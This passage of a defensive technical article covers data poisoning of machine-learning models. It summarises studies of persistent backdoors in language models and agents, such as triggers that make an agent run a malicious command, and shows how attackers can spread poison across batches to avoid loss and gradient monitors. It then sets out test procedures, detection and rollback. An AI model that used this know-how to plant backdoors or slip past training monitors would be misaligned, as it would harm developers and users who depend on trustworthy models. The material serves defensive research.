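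Two studies of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) also found backdoors that survived later training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not remove what remained of the backdoor, and in one test it raised the larger model's rate from 51% to 70%.

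*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The backdoor, which made the model run a malicious command, survived all later stages of clean training. In a 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate reached about 92% when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, but only 10% when the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. With only 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts.

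That last figure also limits how far the 250-document result applies. An attacker may need many more documents to teach a complex action that survives later training than to make a model produce gibberish straight after pretraining. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of documents needed stays nearly constant for larger models or more complex behaviour.

### Ordinary accuracy in the backdoored models

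These experiments tested backdoors, so they do not refute the claim that concentrated poison does more general damage. To check whether their attack preserved ordinary accuracy, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones. Its accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than one percentage point. Five poisoned batches designed to lower accuracy might have done much more harm.

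They also compared one Llama model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, with a model trained on 1,000 clean samples. ARC consists of school science questions, and PIQA tests physical common sense.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

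Fine-tuning lowered both models' accuracy considerably, but the poisoned model did better than the clean one on all three tests. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because its training data were more varied. They attribute part of both models' drop in accuracy to answers that did not name one of the multiple-choice letters. Each score comes from only 100 questions. More importantly, the tests did not compare a clustered attack with a spread-out one, so they cannot show which arrangement harms ordinary accuracy more.

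### Choosing labels from a larger pool

An experiment on availability attacks also found an advantage in wider access, but for a different reason. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied an attacker who can change the labels of some training images but not the images themselves. The attacker controls a share k of every batch and may flip a share b of the labels in that part. The share of the whole batch with flipped labels is

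ρ = k × b

In a batch of 100 images, the attacker might control 10 and flip five of their labels (k = 10%, b = 50%), or control 50 and flip five (k = 50%, b = 10%). In both cases, ρ is 5%. In tests on handwritten 0s and 1s, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that, for the same ρ, a larger k often did more damage than a larger b. When the attacker controlled only a few images, flipping more of their labels had little effect.

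The attacker benefits from a larger k by having more images to choose from. For every image it controls, the attack calculates how much a new label would turn the batch's gradient away from the clean one. In a simple classifier with one set of parameters per class, the gain from changing an image's label from y to c is proportional to

(Δ_c · x) − (Δ_y · x)

x is the image's list of features, and Δ_c and Δ_y are the parts of the clean gradient that belong to the two classes. The attack finds the best new label for each image, then flips the labels with the largest gains. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that, for this kind of classifier and with gradients averaged as usual, no other choice within the budget would turn the gradient further in that update.

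To see why choice helps, suppose the gains from flipping individual labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker who controls only five images and flips all five labels gains an average of 0.5 per flip. An attacker who picks the best five of 10 images averages about 0.73, and one who picks the best five of 50 averages about 0.94. Picking at random would average 0.5 in every case.

In both arrangements, every batch contained flipped labels, and equal values of ρ gave the same poison density. The experiment therefore compared a small pool of candidates with a large one, and did not test whether poison does more harm in one batch or in many. It does suggest that an attacker who can reach the whole dataset has a practical advantage, because they can pick the most damaging samples before deciding where to put them.

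The choice of poisoned samples also matters a great deal for backdoors. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on different sets of poisoned examples from the same pool. The number of examples, trigger, intended behaviour and clean data were the same, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. If an experiment clusters one set of samples and spreads out another, a difference in harm could therefore come from the samples themselves rather than their arrangement.

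### Flipped labels and the length of the gradient

After scaling all images to the same overall size, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also calculated the ratio between the average lengths of the attacker's gradients and honest participants' gradients. A ratio of 1 means the averages were equal.

| Images | Model | Attacker's gradient length ÷ honest gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Logistic regression | 1.0045 |
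| CIFAR-10 photographs | Two-layer network | 1.0004 |
| Handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 1.0282 |
| Handwritten digits | Two-layer network | 1.0186 |

The flipped labels harmed the model by changing the gradient's direction. The attacker's gradients were at most 3% longer on average, so a monitor that checked only gradient length would probably have missed the attack.

The gradient lengths might differ more in a model whose predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For logistic regression, a sample's gradient length depends on the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. If a two-class model gives each class a 50% chance, the gradient is equally long whichever label the image has. If the model gives the correct class a 99% chance, flipping the label makes the gradient 99 times as long. The ratios in the table therefore may not apply to a classifier that rarely makes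 mistakes.

### Images that imitate a harmful gradient

A small amount of poison in every batch can also destroy a model's general accuracy. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses gradient inversion, which researchers first used to reconstruct private training images from the gradients those images had produced. The attacker starts with a harmful gradient and adjusts an image's pixels until the image produces a gradient as close as possible to the harmful one.

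The attacker knows the model's current parameters and has some similar data, but does not see the clean part of the batch. At each update, the attacker calculates a harmful gradient, creates images whose gradients imitate it and adds them to the batch. The images must have valid pixel values, which limits the gradients they can produce.

When 1% of every batch was poisoned and the network was trained with plain gradient descent, three out of four training runs on CIFAR-10 diverged, and the attack could reduce the network to chance accuracy. The most effective version added a calculated error to the clean average gradient, based on how much each entry of the gradient normally varied between samples. It was not designed to reverse the clean gradient, because at a density of 1% that would require the poisoned images' average gradient to be more than 99 times as long as the clean average.

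The Adam optimizer prevented the collapse, and Bouaziz and colleagues attribute this to its rescaling of gradients. Without poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, after four epochs. With 1% poison, the best accuracy was still above 66%. With 20%, it was between 61.2% and 62.5%, and the network took 17 to 34 epochs to reach it.

These runs show that dispersed poison can severely harm a model. They don't show that it does more harm than clustered poison, because every batch in every run was poisoned. The attacker also made new images for each update to suit the changing model, which someone who uploads a fixed set before training could not do. Bouaziz and colleagues say that these repeated interventions limit how practical the attack is.

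A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to comparing one heavily poisoned update with several lightly poisoned ones. The researchers trained a network on a simple two-dimensional classification problem, then added copies of a single poisoned point. One update with 10% poison brought the network close to random guessing. At 0.5% poison, this took several updates. Twenty updates at 0.5% would use roughly as many poisoned points as one at 10%, so spreading the poison would have been more efficient if fewer than 20 updates were enough, but the paper does not give the number.

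### Splitting the budget between two stages of training

A language model usually goes through several stages of training after pretraining, often with data from different sources, so an attacker may be able to divide poisoned samples between stages as well as between batches. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on example answers and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The table gives results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

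| Poison in fine-tuning | Poison in DPO | Attack success rate after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Splitting a nominal poison budget of 1.5% between fine-tuning and DPO worked better than using it all in either stage, and the success rate rose faster during DPO. But an attack with 2% in fine-tuning and 0.5% in DPO did much worse than one with 1.5% in DPO alone, despite its larger nominal budget. The amount of poison in DPO seems to have mattered more than how evenly the attacker divided it between the stages.

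The percentages also refer to different datasets. In fine-tuning, they are shares of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. In DPO, they are shares of the preference pairs. If there were more than 4,500 pairs, the split attack used fewer poisoned samples in total than the attack on DPO alone, which would make its advantage more impressive. If there were fewer than 4,500 pairs, the split attack used more poisoned samples than the attack on DPO alone.

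The two stages depended on each other even more when Sanderson and colleagues replaced DPO with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model scores the answers. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model's data had almost no effect, but poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. The researchers conclude that clean preference training deactivates an earlier backdoor without removing it, so later poison can bring it back.

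This resembles the teach-and-reinforce attack on data streams, in which later poison reinforces the effect of earlier poison. However, the two stages train the model in different ways, and Sanderson and colleagues chose the poisoned examples at random within each stage. Their results therefore show that poisoning more than one stage helps the attacker, but not whether clustering or spreading the samples within a stage does more harm.

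## Testing a training pipeline against both arrangements

The published comparisons used different models, optimisers, learning rates and attacks, so a defender can't tell from them which arrangement would do more harm to another training run. The defender can find out by training small copies of the model on data that differ only in where the poisoned samples appear. The poison can be harmless, because the test compares arrangements of the same samples.

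### Choosing a harmless poison

Random wrong labels are the easiest poison to make, but they may understate the effect of a full batch. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) proposes that their gradients roughly cancel within a batch. Consistent wrong labels, such as "dog" on every poisoned cat picture, all push the model in a similar direction. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) compares the two on photographs in 100 categories. At a high rate of mislabelling, accuracy was 61.65% with random errors and 33.39% with systematic ones. Consistent wrong labels are therefore the better stand-in for an availability attack.

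To test with a backdoor, the defender can use a harmless marker, such as a small coloured square on an image or a phrase that makes a language model switch to German. Souly and colleagues chose language switching partly because it is easy to score objectively and the score depends little on the model's general ability. Models can't learn some markers, so a trial run is worthwhile. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, tried three triggers on a model of DNA sequences, and one never worked because it ended in one of the most common tokens in the data.

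*Apertus* (2025) reports adding harmless poison to the real training run of an open language model. The pretraining data included 50 conversations, each added twice, to teach benign behaviours that later training could easily overwrite. Testing on a separate copy of the model is safer because the defender can delete the copy afterwards.

### Choosing the number of poisoned samples

A test cannot show a difference between the arrangements if the marker always works or never works. The number of poisoned samples should therefore fall in the range where an attack sometimes succeeds, which differs greatly between pipelines. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), average success rose from 46% with 18 poisoned examples to 69% with 22, and to over 90% with 23. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, no attack reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned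 examples.

A short pilot with dispersed poison can establish the range of poison budgets to test. If the resulting budget is smaller than a batch, the densest possible arrangement puts all the poisoned samples in a single batch.

### The steps in order

1. Copy the pipeline. Shrink the model and the clean dataset if necessary, but keep the optimiser, batch size, normalisation, gradient clipping and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Schwarzschild and colleagues found that random flips and crops cut the success of one attack to 51% and another to 19%. If the copy starts from a saved model, load the optimiser's running averages too, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia.

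2. Choose the poisoned samples once and use the same ones in every arrangement. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that success rates in a few of its tests varied by more than 10 percentage points (one standard deviation), depending on which examples were drawn.

3. Put the clean samples in a fixed order and insert the poisoned ones at the chosen positions. This prevents the order of the clean data from affecting the comparison. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), an attacker who only chose the order of 100 unaltered examples lowered a digit classifier's accuracy after two epochs from 95.5% to 93.8%. In the running example, inserting the poison this way moves each clean sample by at most one batch between arrangements.

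4. Train a control for each arrangement, with the same samples in the same positions but unaltered. A batch of 100 cats might harm the model even if every label is right, and the control shows how much of the harm comes from grouping them.

5. Use each poisoned sample the same number of times and make the same total number of updates in every run. The simplest way is to train for one epoch.

6. Keep the learning rate constant in the main comparison, so that early and late poison arrive at the same rate. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared 36 pairs of poisoned models at two learning rates, one double the other, and all 16 successful attacks occurred at the higher rate. The random seeds may not have matched in half of the pairs. Then repeat the test with the real schedule, because that is what an attacker would face.

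7. Save the model immediately after the last poisoned update and after fixed amounts of further clean training.

8. Repeat the whole set with new random seeds. For each seed, draw a new set of poisoned samples, a new clean order and, if training starts from scratch, new starting parameters. Use these in every arrangement, so that differences within a seed come from the arrangement.

### Separating density from position

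A full batch of poison at the end of training differs from fully mixed poison in both density and position. If the full batch does more harm, the defender cannot tell from this comparison whether to limit the poison in each batch or to add clean training at the end.

The four arrangements from the worked example can separate these effects: one full batch, ten consecutive batches with ten poisoned samples each, ten evenly spaced batches with ten each, and one sample in every batch. The defender should test the full batch and the consecutive run at the start, middle and end of training, which makes eight arrangements with the other two.

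Moving the fully poisoned batch from the start of training to the end changes only its position. Replacing a fully poisoned batch at the end with ten consecutive batches lowers the density from 100% to 10% and leaves the position nearly the same. Spacing those ten batches out keeps the density at 10% and puts clean updates between them.

### What to measure, and when

Overall accuracy can hide severe damage to one class. If a classifier has ten equally common classes and accuracy on one falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 4 percentage points. The defender should therefore also report the accuracy of the worst class.

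Average attack success can mislead in the same way. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports 900 attacks on pictures of planes, with an average success rate of 79%. About 59% of the attacks worked in every trial, while 17% worked in fewer than two trials out of five.

To test for a backdoor with a trigger, the defender needs to measure how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, without it, and with a similar but different trigger. If the defender took only the first measurement, a model that always answers in German would look as if it had a perfect backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on fully poisoned batches, the model still behaved normally on prompts without a trigger, but sometimes switched language when the prompt contained a similar-looking trigger. This error soon faded with clean training, so a single late measurement would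 have missed it.

Training loss is a poor substitute for these tests. *SilentCall* reports one set of four runs whose final losses were within 0.007 of one another, but whose attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The timing of tests matters because models forget some of what they have just learned. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found that the likelihood a language model gave to a batch of text jumped immediately after training on it, then lost much of that gain. In the running example, the defender could test the model immediately after the last poisoned update, then after 10, 30 and 100 clean updates. Each result should be compared with the control at the same update, since a model poisoned early has had less training when it is first tested.

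### How many runs

Some attacks' success rates vary much more than others' between training runs. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with four backdoor attacks, using five random seeds for each. For three attacks, the success rate varied by less than half a percentage point, but for the fourth, which warps images slightly, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

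In the middle range of budgets, a standard deviation of 20 points between runs is realistic. If the runs are independent, three runs of each arrangement give a standard error of about 16 points on the difference between the two averages, so a gap of 30 points could be chance. Ten runs of each reduce the standard error to about 9 points, and using the same seeds in both arrangements may reduce it further.

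The defender should fix the positions of the full batch in advance rather than draw them at random. In the one-parameter example, a full batch did more harm than dispersed poison only in the last 22 of 100 positions. Five random positions would miss all 22 about 29% of the time. Because a full batch can produce a few very bad outcomes among many mild ones, the defender should also report the lowest and highest results as well as the average.

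Testing eight arrangements, each with wrong labels, a marker and a control, takes 24 runs per seed, or 240 for ten seeds. If that is too many, the defender can drop the middle positions or put several sets of samples, each with a different marker, in one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk did ten experiments in a single pretraining run, altering 1.8% of the data, and found negligible interactions between them. A defender who combines sets should swap the markers between arrangements in other runs, in case one marker is easier to learn. Combining sets is unsuitable for wrong labels, because damage to general accuracy would affect every experiment in the run.

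### Errors that change the arrangement

The program should log which samples contribute to each model update. Most of the errors below are visible in this log, so the defender should check it before concluding that the arrangement makes no difference.

The most common error is to leave shuffling on. All the arrangements then give similar results, and most batches in the log contain zero to three poisoned samples. PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025) describes a `batch_sampler` option that lets the defender list the samples for each batch and cannot be combined with shuffling. The option does not work for streamed data, whose order depends on the code that supplies the stream. If four processes load a stream that has not been divided between them, each may supply the whole dataset, and the model then trains on every poisoned sample four times. Another setting discards an incomplete final batch,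 which could remove poisoned samples placed at the end.

Reshuffling between epochs scatters the poisoned batch from the second epoch on, so in a ten-epoch run the poison is concentrated only in the first epoch. The two arrangements then give different results after one epoch but similar results by the end. The defender can avoid this by training for one epoch or by repeating the same order in every epoch. If the real pipeline reshuffles every epoch, the defender should also test with reshuffling.

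Gradient accumulation makes the real batch larger than the group of samples loaded at once. The program adds up the gradients from several groups before making one update, usually because the groups do not all fit in memory together. If it accumulates four groups of 100, a group full of poison makes up only 25% of the batch, and an epoch of 10,000 samples has 25 updates instead of 100. Averaging gradients across several processors has the same effect. The log shows fewer updates than loaded groups.

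Souly and colleagues adjusted gradient accumulation to keep Pythia's original batch size of 1,024, but matching the total batch size may not be enough. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models trained with 8,192 samples per update. Accuracy on unfamiliar test cases was 63% when the program loaded all the samples together and 38% when it accumulated gradients over four groups. The defender should report both the total batch size and the size of each group and, where possible, match both to the real pipeline.

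Rounding can change the total number of poisoned samples when a program adds poison to each batch during assembly. With a poison rate of 0.3% and a batch size of 100, each batch should contain 0.3 poisoned samples. Rounding down removes all the poison, while rounding up puts one poisoned sample in every batch and raises the rate to 1%. Tajalli and colleagues instead put one poisoned sample in 30% of the batches, which kept the overall rate at 0.3% on average. They also chose batch sizes partly so that a 5% rate would give a whole number of poisoned samples, with five in a batch of 100 or one in a batch of 20.

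Even when the poisoning rate is right on average, the two arrangements can contain different numbers of poisoned samples. Suppose limited memory forces the defender to use batches of 32 in the running example, which gives an average of 0.32 poisoned samples per batch. If the program adds one poisoned sample to each batch with a probability of 0.32, the total is usually between 84 and 116, while the concentrated arrangement has exactly 100. The defender can fix this by choosing exactly 100 of the 313 batches to receive one poisoned sample each, and can detect the error by comparing the logged total with the budget.

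### A filled-in example

All the figures in this table are invented to show how a defender might report a test of the running example, using a ten-class image classifier and ten seeds. The accuracy figures come from runs with consistent wrong labels, and the marker success figures from separate runs with a coloured square. Each entry gives the average, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. The controls for all the arrangements gave similar results, so they share one row.

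| Arrangement | Clean updates since the last poison | Overall accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Marker success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no poison | – | 90% (89–91) | 81% (79–83) | 1% (0–2) |
| One full batch, first | 99 | 89% (88–91) | 78% (72–82) | 13% (0–47) |
| One full batch, last | 0 | 79% (64–87) | 22% (0–58) | 38% (3–94) |
| One full batch, last | 100 | 89% (87–91) | 77% (70–82) | 14% (0–51) |
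| Ten consecutive batches, last | 0 | 82% (75–87) | 31% (8–56) | 71% (45–92) |
| Ten consecutive batches, last | 100 | 89% (88–91) | 78% (73–82) | 40% (18–66) |
| One sample in every batch | 0 | 89% (88–90) | 74% (70–78) | 83% (74–91) |
| One sample in every batch | 100 | 90% (89–91) | 80% (77–82) | 57% (44–69) |

With these results, a late full batch would harm accuracy more than dispersed poison if the developer released the model immediately, but 100 clean updates would repair most of the damage. Dispersed poison would create a more effective backdoor, both immediately and after clean training. The full batch's backdoor worked almost perfectly in at least one run and hardly at all in another, so its average of 38% would not reliably predict the result of any single attack.

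## Detecting a batch full of poisoned samples

Poisoned samples are easier to detect when they fill one batch than when they are spread out, because their effects on the batch's mean loss add up. Suppose the losses of clean samples have a standard deviation of σ. The mean loss of 100 clean samples then has a standard deviation, or standard error, of σ/10. If each poisoned sample has a loss σ higher than a clean one, a batch of 100 poisoned samples raises the mean by 10 standard errors, while one poisoned sample in a batch of 100 raises it by 0.1 standard errors.

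Looking at the whole dataset helps only a little. The 100 poisoned samples raise the mean loss of all 10,000 by σ/100, which is 1 standard error for a sample that large. In general, K poisoned samples among n samples raise the mean by

K ÷ √n standard errors

Dispersed poison is even harder to detect than this suggests, because a monitor usually learns what is normal from earlier batches in the same run. If those batches contain just as much poison, there is no difference to find. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw no significant spikes in loss or gradient length in the pretraining run described earlier, although they had altered 1.8% of its data.

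The figure of 10 standard errors applies if clean batches differ only by chance. If some are naturally harder than others, and this adds variation of 0.2σ between batches, a fully poisoned batch is only about 4.5 standard deviations from the average clean batch.

### The attacker's trade-off between damage and visibility

An attacker who wants to lower general accuracy must balance damage against the risk of detection. The table uses the one-parameter example, where a larger shift means more damage. The third column shows the signal when the monitor averages the loss over exactly the batches that contain poison.

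| Arrangement of 100 poisoned samples | Signal in each batch (standard errors) | Signal over all poisoned batches | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Two consecutive batches, 50 in each | 5 | 7.1 | 0.98 |
| Five consecutive batches, 20 in each | 2 | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Ten consecutive batches, 10 in each | 1 | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Every batch, 1 in each | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

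Splitting the poison between two batches halves the signal in each but barely reduces the damage. If the poison is split among five batches, no single batch looks unusual, and the attack still causes 85% of its largest shift. The defender should therefore also monitor averages over several consecutive batches, although each extra average adds false alarms.

This trade-off may not exist for a backdoor. In the language-model experiments described earlier, spreading out the poisoned samples usually worked at least as well as clustering them, so an attacker could make them harder to detect without weakening the attack.

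### False alarms over a long run

A threshold that rarely gives a false alarm in 100 batches can give many in a million batches. The table assumes that the mean losses of clean batches follow a normal distribution. The last column shows how often the monitor would miss a half-poisoned batch whose true signal is 5 standard errors.

| Alarm threshold (standard errors) | False alarms in 100 batches | False alarms in 1 million batches | Half-poisoned batches missed |
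|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 1,350 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.003 | 32 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 7 | almost none | 0.000001 | 98% |

Real training runs produce far more extreme losses than a normal distribution predicts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open language models, measures how far each update's loss lies above a rolling median. It divides that distance by a robust estimate of the standard deviation and counts a spike when the result exceeds 5. Four of the models trained for 1.1 million updates each, so a normal distribution would predict about 0.3 false alarms per model. Each final model's training history contained between 30 and 403 spikes.

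A defender should set the alarm threshold from the run's past updates. If the team can investigate one alarm a week and the run makes 20,000 updates a week, the threshold should be the level that about one in 20,000 past updates exceeded.

### Mean loss and gradient length

Monitoring the mean loss takes almost no extra compute, because the program already calculates it. The loss is also available before the update, so the program can hold back a suspicious batch before it changes the model. Many monitors react later. The one in *K2-Horizon* checks the log every 30 minutes and restarts training only if the loss stays high for ten updates in a row. This avoids false alarms from single noisy updates, but it would also miss a single poisoned batch unless the batch did lasting damage.

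Unpoisoned data can raise the loss too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) examined the batches at which an earlier language model's loss or gradient had spiked and found many long runs of repeated text. Leaving these out of the loss removed many of the gradient spikes, but not all. The same text could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one data order but not another. Changes in the mix of data sources also affect the loss. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small language model's average training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 between 150 billion and 250 billion tokens, while its loss on a fixed held-out set fell from 2.65 to 2.61.

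Measuring gradient length also takes almost no extra computation in a program that clips gradients, since clipping already requires it. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared poisoned and clean gradients on small pictures of clothing. They blended coats into pictures labelled as dresses, and in another test added a white square as a backdoor trigger. The poisoned samples had longer gradients on average. The gap was wider when the poison was stronger, and when the model had already learned the clean data, whose gradients were then small.

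As in the Adam example, a batch full of poisoned samples can have a large average gradient even when no single sample has a large gradient. A clean batch of similar samples, such as 100 pages from one website, can also have a large average gradient.

*OPEN-1B* gives enough detail to estimate how many false alarms a threshold on gradient length would raise. After the first 1,300 updates, the median gradient length was 0.128, so a poisoned batch with a gradient ten times as long would reach about 1.3. A threshold of 1 would catch it, but about 130 other updates also exceeded 1. The team used a threshold of 5, which only two updates in this period exceeded, but the poisoned batch would also stay below it. In 32 runs of very small language models, *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) found 4,089 gradients more than five times the recent median among 11.6 million updates, or about 128 per run.

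A model can be failing even when its gradient length is normal. In one failing run in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025), a measure of gradient size fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the instability developed.

### Gradient direction

The directions of two gradients are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A monitor can compare each batch's gradient with an average of recent ones. Adam already stores such an average, so the comparison takes one extra multiplication and addition per parameter.

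*Directional Consistency as a Complementary Optimization Signal* (2026) tests this on a two-parameter problem in which the gradient reversed along one axis at every step. Comparing consecutive gradients detected the reversals perfectly, while a rule based on gradient length detected only 29% of them. But the problem had no random variation between batches. In a large model, two clean batches may have almost unrelated gradients, so a cosine between them that is near zero or slightly negative would be normal.

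Comparing the direction of a batch's gradient with the recent average is most useful when the poison pushes the model away from what it learns from clean data. A backdoor may instead change parameters that the model barely uses on clean data, in which case its gradient is at right angles to the average and looks like noise. A run of similar poisoned batches could still stand out because their gradients point in unusually similar directions, but so would clean data that arrive in blocks, such as a long series of legal documents.

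### The share of samples from one source

Counting how many samples in a batch come from each source takes little computation, and the program can do it before training on the batch, but it needs a reliable record of where each sample came from. If one source supplies 1% of a well-shuffled dataset, a batch of 100 contains one of its samples on average, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. An alarm triggered by ten or more therefore means that something has disturbed the shuffling, even if every sample looks ordinary.

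The count fails if the attacker's samples appear to come from many sources. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains. Samples from many such domains would not share an obvious source. False alarms are also common when the data are not shuffled, because an honest hospital or news agency may deliver thousands of records at once.

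### Accuracy on trusted data

The most direct check is to test the model on trusted held-out data before and after an update, but this also takes the most compute. Training on a sample takes roughly three times as much compute as testing on it, so testing 1,000 images after every batch of 100 would take over three times as much as the training itself. Testing only every 100 updates, and after any update that another signal flags, takes much less. The regular tests add about 3% to the training compute.

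Small changes in accuracy are hard to interpret. Suppose a normal update changes whether the model is right on 20 of the 1,000 images, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The measured accuracy then varies by about 0.45 percentage points, so a drop of one point could be chance. Larger drops can be temporary. *K2-Horizon* describes a model whose scores on two standard tests fell by about 28 and 15 points at one checkpoint, with no spike in the loss, and recovered by the next.

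Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of a backdoor. Trusted data are also hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned samples whose labels had not been changed. One detector that relied on 100 supposedly clean images performed worse than guessing when just one of them was poisoned.

### Finding out whether an alarm is poison

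The first step after an alarm is to recompute the same update, because hardware faults can also make the gradient jump. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) demonstrates this and proposes the same check. If the jump disappears, the fault was probably in the hardware. If it remains, the cause lies in the data, the model or the program.

The losses on the next batches help show whether a batch was just unusual or the model has been damaged. If the loss is high for one update and then returns to normal, that batch was unusual but did little immediate harm. If ordinary batches afterwards also have high losses, an earlier update probably damaged the model. The batch just before the rise may have caused the damage, since the program measures each batch's loss before applying its update.

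A defender has to know which samples a batch contained to inspect it. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes a tool that retrieves the batch a language model was trained on at a given update. *OPEN-1B* fixes the order of all the data in advance, so an auditor can rebuild any batch on a single device, however many processors the original run used. It also makes every calculation exactly repeatable, which made training about five times slower than with an optimised program. A defender who only needs to recover a batch can fix the data order without making the calculations repeatable.

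Many loss spikes have little to do with bad data. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces seven spikes in a small language model to Adam's running average of squared gradients, which had shrunk until the updates became too large. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) could not link its spikes to particular training samples, and prevented them by changing the normalisation and Adam's settings.

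If the batch does contain poison, it can help the defender find similar poison elsewhere in the dataset. Han and colleagues' method starts from a small set of samples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, and flags training images that resemble the poisoned ones. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that used no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

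### Skipping a suspicious batch

Several teams have skipped updates when the loss or gradient rose suddenly. In *OPEN-1B*, the program skipped five updates when the gradient norm exceeded 5, which happened twice. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a language model with about 300 billion parameters, describes skipping the update at a loss spike and then scattering the batch's samples randomly through later batches. If the spike continued, the program lowered the learning rate.

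Reusing the samples makes sense for honest data, but it would disperse poisoned samples that had been concentrated in one batch. In the one-parameter example, this would greatly reduce the worst damage to accuracy, but it could also make a backdoor most effective. A defender who suspects an attack should set the samples aside until someone has examined them.

Skipping batches does not help if the model itself is unstable. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained language models at high learning rates, skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, and restored an earlier state of the optimiser, but new spikes appeared later. In another test, ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well. Removing every unusual sample can therefore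 make a model learn less well even when nobody is attacking.

### Checkpoints and rollback

If the poisoned update has changed the model, the defender can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. The checkpoint should also include the position in the data and the running averages kept by an optimiser such as Adam. Otherwise training may resume on the wrong batch or with the wrong averages.

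Saving more often costs time but reduces the work lost in each rollback. Suppose a save takes as long as c updates, the program saves every n updates, and the team rolls back once every M updates. The average cost per update is about

c/n + n/(2M)

which is lowest when n = √(2cM). If a save takes as long as three updates and the team rolls back once every 10,000, the best interval is about 245 updates. This is close to the 250 in *K2-Horizon*. The formula assumes that the team notices the problem immediately, so a slow monitor also needs older checkpoints. The *K2-Horizon* team deleted most old copies but usually kept one every 5,000 updates.

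The defender can find the responsible batch by replaying the updates between the last good checkpoint and the first bad one in their original order. Testing the model halfway shows which half contains the drop in accuracy, and repeating this narrows 250 updates down to one in about eight tests. The defender should then replay these updates without the suspected batch. If the damage still occurs, something else contributed.

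A loss spike that recurs at the same point in training does not prove that the batch is bad. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near update 199,555. The team resumed repeatedly from update 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached update 199,538 spiked within the next few updates. After the team rolled back to update 196,000, the model passed the same point without a spike. If the replays used the same data in the same order, the spike must have depended on the model's state as well as the batch.

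Rollback can also fail against the accumulative attack described earlier, in which a long preparation makes the model vulnerable before one batch breaks it. With 1,000 updates of preparation and a checkpoint every 250, the latest checkpoint before the collapse already includes the effects of most of the preparation, yet its accuracy looks almost normal. Removing the last batch won't solve the problem either, because that batch may be clean and another clean one could cause the same collapse.

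The defender has to return to a checkpoint from before the preparation, but no alarm goes off when the preparation begins. The defender can estimate the start by applying the damaging batch once to each older checkpoint and measuring the drop in accuracy. The drop should be smaller for checkpoints closer to the start of the preparation. Training must then continue without the source of the altered data, or the attacker can start again.

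### Poison that looks ordinary

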